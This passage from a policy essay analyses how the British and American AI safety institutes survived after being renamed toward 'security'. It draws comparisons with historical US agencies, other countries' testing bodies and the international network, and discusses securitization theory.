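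Allies seem to help agencies survive. *Policy Networks and the US Congressional Efforts to Terminate* (2012) compares four agencies that Congress tried to abolish in the 1980s and 1990s. Three disappeared: the Civil Aeronautics Board, the Interstate Commerce Commission and the Office of Technology Assessment. The National Endowment for the Arts survived, which the article attributes to the lively network of people and organisations around it. The Office of Technology Assessment was the most like the AI institutes, because it was a small group of experts who advised politicians on technology. It was established by statute, but Congress stopped its funding in 1995.

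The US centre had supporters in both parties and letters from dozens of organisations, so it was better defended than that office. But its best-known supporters in Congress went quiet in February 2025, when it most needed them, which weakens this explanation. They may have lobbied in private.

Daniel Carpenter's history of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), *Reputation and Power* (2010), explains why the quality of the staff might matter. Carpenter argues that an agency gains freedom from politicians when several audiences believe it does something valuable that nobody else can do. The FDA's standing owed much to Frances Kelsey, a reviewer who refused to approve thalidomide before the world learned that it caused birth defects. Congress gave the agency stronger powers in 1962.

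Neither AI institute has had a public success of that kind. The British one has come closer, because it publishes widely and developers credit it with finding weaknesses in their models. Axios named the American centre's good technical reputation among companies and former officials as one reason it survived in 2025. The halt in publication in 2026 was therefore more damaging than it may look, because that reputation depends on people seeing the centre's work.

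Finally, stronger models and more serious incidents increased the demand for testing. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, mention AI agents hacking governments and terrorists trying to weaponise language models, and write that founding the British institute looks like a shrewder bet "with each passing day". This is probably the best explanation for the institute's growing importance in 2026. It explains the spring of 2025 less well, because most of these incidents happened later. Demand for testing also does not guarantee the survival of a particular tester, as the American centre's experience showed when the president gave the National Security Agency a leading role.

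Germany allows a partial check, since it had no existing institute to save. Its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create one, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026). The idea had gained wider attention during a public debate about whether attackers could use Anthropic's Claude Mythos against the country's financial system. Fear of a powerful model was enough to lead Germany to create a new testing body without any rebranding, though it did choose "security" for the name.

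### Countries that kept "safety"

Several other governments kept the old word or adopted it afresh.

| Body | Main words in its name | What it was doing |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore AI Safety Institute | Safety | Published advice in 2026 on testing whole AI systems and not just the model inside |
| Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Safety | Published advice in 2026 on what testers should disclose |
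| Australia's AI Safety Institute | Safety | Announced in November 2025, after both renamings |
| France's INESIA | Evaluation and security | Published advice in 2026 on testing with limited resources |
| Germany's DE-AISI | Security | Still choosing a city and settling its remit in September 2026 |

The Singaporean, Canadian and French papers all appear in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), and nothing in them suggests that an institute's name affected its work. The Canadian paper argues for as much openness as possible, except about the details of tests on weapons and cyberattacks. The renamed British institute follows a similar policy.

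An AI testing body can therefore survive with "safety" in its name. But Canada and Singapore are weak evidence on whether the US institute could have kept the word, because in both countries the party that founded the institute was still in power. South Korea is a closer comparison. The opposition won its presidency in June 2025, about half a year after its institute opened, and South Korea was still a member of the international network in July 2026. But none of these countries' leaders treated AI safety as a partisan cause, as Trump's officials did.

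Keeping the word "safety" also has support in places with no institute to defend. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, published in August 2025 after the British and American name changes, proposes a continental AI Safety Institute for Africa. Kenya was the only African country in the international network of AI safety institutes. The proposal covers research on both safety and security.

Germany's debate shows that an institute's name does little to settle its remit. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wants the country's AI Security Institute to study only large threats from frontier models to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in employment, healthcare and policing as well, according to Wählisch. The German word *Sicherheit* means both safety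 and security, which may be one reason the argument is about the remit rather than the name. Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) notes that the Chinese word *ānquán* also covers both.

### The international network

The network of institutes grew out of the AI summit in Seoul, where governments signed a statement on 21 May 2024 on cooperation in AI safety science. It formally began in San Francisco on 21 November, sixteen days after Trump won the American election. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In its mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) described its members as technical organisations that aim to "advance AI safety".

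The network kept its name for a year, then became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science after a meeting in San Diego in early December 2025, held alongside the research conference NeurIPS. *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025) reported that the change reflected a "re-focus" of its priorities. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* gives much the same reason and adds that public trust is vital to the adoption of AI. Britain became the network's coordinator.

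An obvious guess is that the new name was meant to keep the Americans in, but no member has said so publicly. The United States did stay, and the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* counts this among the Trump administration's policies on AI risk. But it had also stayed during the six months when its own centre had dropped "safety" from its name and the network hadn't, so Washington could at least tolerate the old name for that long.

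Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) lists joint evaluations and shared resources as part of the network's mission before the change. Since then, its main product has been advice on method. In July 2026 the members met again in Seoul and completed their first guide to good practice, written mainly for outside evaluators. The guide covers how to choose benchmarks, make results comparable, get a model's best performance and keep proper logs. Scores from different countries mean little without this work, and a government can support it without taking a view on how dangerous AI is.

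*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) is harsher, arguing that the network's role in coordinating tests had become "increasingly nominal" because the United States had withdrawn from joint testing. That was a fair worry in April, but three months later the British and American bodies published their joint assessment of Kimi K3. Because they did so as a pair, it is better evidence about their own relationship than about the network.

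Eight of the network's ten members had no part in the US or UK renaming, yet they also accepted a network name without "safety" in it. The network works by agreement, so its members may have chosen the least controversial name because it was the easiest to agree on.

### What kind of survival

James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen's *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010) is useful for the fourth premise because it describes how an institution can change a lot without being abolished. In what the book calls conversion, people use the existing rules for new purposes. In layering, people add new rules to the old ones. In drift, the rules stay the same, but their effect changes because the world around them has changed.

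The American centre is mostly a case of conversion. It still tests models under voluntary agreements, but Lutnick gave the tests a competitive purpose and made Chinese models the subject of its public reports. Wählisch takes the episode as a warning that a new administration can easily redirect such a body, and recommends stable funding, open research priorities and the freedom to publish inconvenient results.

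Britain's institute looks more like a case of layering. Kyle added a criminal misuse team and removed one subject, bias, while the rest of the programme kept growing. The institute's larger problem is drift, which has nothing to do with its name. Its founders designed it to test models shortly before release, but companies now use their best models internally for months before releasing them.

National security was part of both institutes' work from the start, so neither case is a simple conversion, in which a minister turns a safety body into a security body. Carvao (2025) argues that "language is never neutral", and he is right that the department's stated purpose changed with the name. But the centre still tests for chemical and cyber risks, which shows that its work changed less than the stated purpose did.

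Philip Selznick's *TVA and the Grass Roots* (1949) describes how the Tennessee Valley Authority, a New Deal agency, changed as it won allies. Local interests were suspicious of the agency, so it let the established farm organisations and agricultural colleges run much of its farm programme. Selznick called this co-optation, meaning that an organisation brings outsiders into its decisions to protect itself. The allies did protect the authority, but they also led it to give up part of its policy on public land and to take their side against other New Deal agencies.

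The American centre's supporters were offering a similar bargain. Companies would back a permanent centre that could not regulate them, and the 2026 House bill would also stop it from publishing their information without consent. Security agencies would bring expertise and secrecy. Each concession makes sense on its own, but together they leave the centre able to say little publicly about the American models it was founded to test.

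In an older American case, an agency took on a new purpose that outlasted the emergency it was created for. The government set up what became the Federal Energy Administration in late 1973 to deal with the Arab oil embargo, and expected to need it for a couple of years. By 1976 the agency had adopted the goal of "energy independence", meaning that the country would import no fuel. Washington Monthly's *Why the Sun Will Never Set on the Federal Empire* (1976) complained that a militia had become "a standing army". The next year Congress folded the agency into the new Department of Energy, where its work continued, though under Lewis's rules this counts as the end of the agency.

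### Translation or surrender

Supporters of the new vocabulary can argue that politicians who won't pay for AI safety may pay for protection against cyberattacks, and that the tests are largely the same. Kyle made a version of this argument when he told Parliament that none of the government's plans for growth through AI was possible without mitigating AI's risks. This gave ministers who mainly wanted growth a reason to keep the institute.

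The choice of word might still have drawbacks, for reasons that Ole Wæver, a Danish scholar of international relations, gives in *Securitization and Desecuritization*. He argues that calling something a security problem is itself an act, like making a promise. The speaker claims a special right for the state to use whatever means are necessary, and the state's elites decide what counts as a security problem. He doubts that environmental damage, for example, is best treated as one, because "security" suggests an attack and a defence and gives the state the central role.

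He later developed the theory with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). E-International Relations' *Conceptualizing Security* summarises their view that treating an issue as a security matter lifts it above normal politics, and that in the abstract it is better to return issues to normal politics. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* gives the usual test for securitization, which is whether someone presents a thing as an existential threat to justify urgent and exceptional measures.

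By that test, the renamings of 2025 hardly counted as securitisation. Kyle promised that testing would not be a barrier to the market, and Lutnick promised fewer limits on innovators. The talk of existential threats had come from the safety side in 2023. The theory is a much better fit for events in the United States in June 2026, when officials ordered classified hacking tests, stopped the centre's reports and used export controls against Anthropic based on verbal evidence.

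It is doubtful that the new vocabulary helped to cause those events. Biden had already told the centre to work with the National Security Agency on classified tests, and officials in 2026 were reacting to models that were good at hacking. An institute with "safety" in its name would have faced the same pressure. But the centre's supporters would have been in a better position to object if they had not spent a year describing its work as national security.

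*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* makes a different criticism, arguing that the British change removed the concerns of civil society groups from the institute's scope and made it harder for affected people to challenge decisions. In the institute's defence, it never handled complaints about biased systems, and regulators and courts are better suited to that work. But the groups that care about discrimination were potential political allies. If an active network of allies protects agencies, an institute that gives those groups nothing will have fewer defenders the next time it needs them.

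*Position* (2026) raises a related worry about catastrophic risks. It accepts that each renaming had its own cause, but argues that the new names were part of a wider move away from presenting checks for catastrophic risk before release as the main public reason for this work. It includes the summits in this pattern, since their names went from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. The British institute's research is a good answer to this worry, because its work on loss of control grew under the new name. In November 2026 it still had the people and the evidence to warn the prime minister, who then spoke openly about AI "safety". He could not have consulted the institute if ministers had closed it in 2025 over a word.

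The best argument for translation is that a government can change a name back much more easily than it can reassemble a team of researchers. This holds only while the vocabulary stays easy to change, but the June draft of the 2026 House bill would write the American centre's new vocabulary into law for five years.
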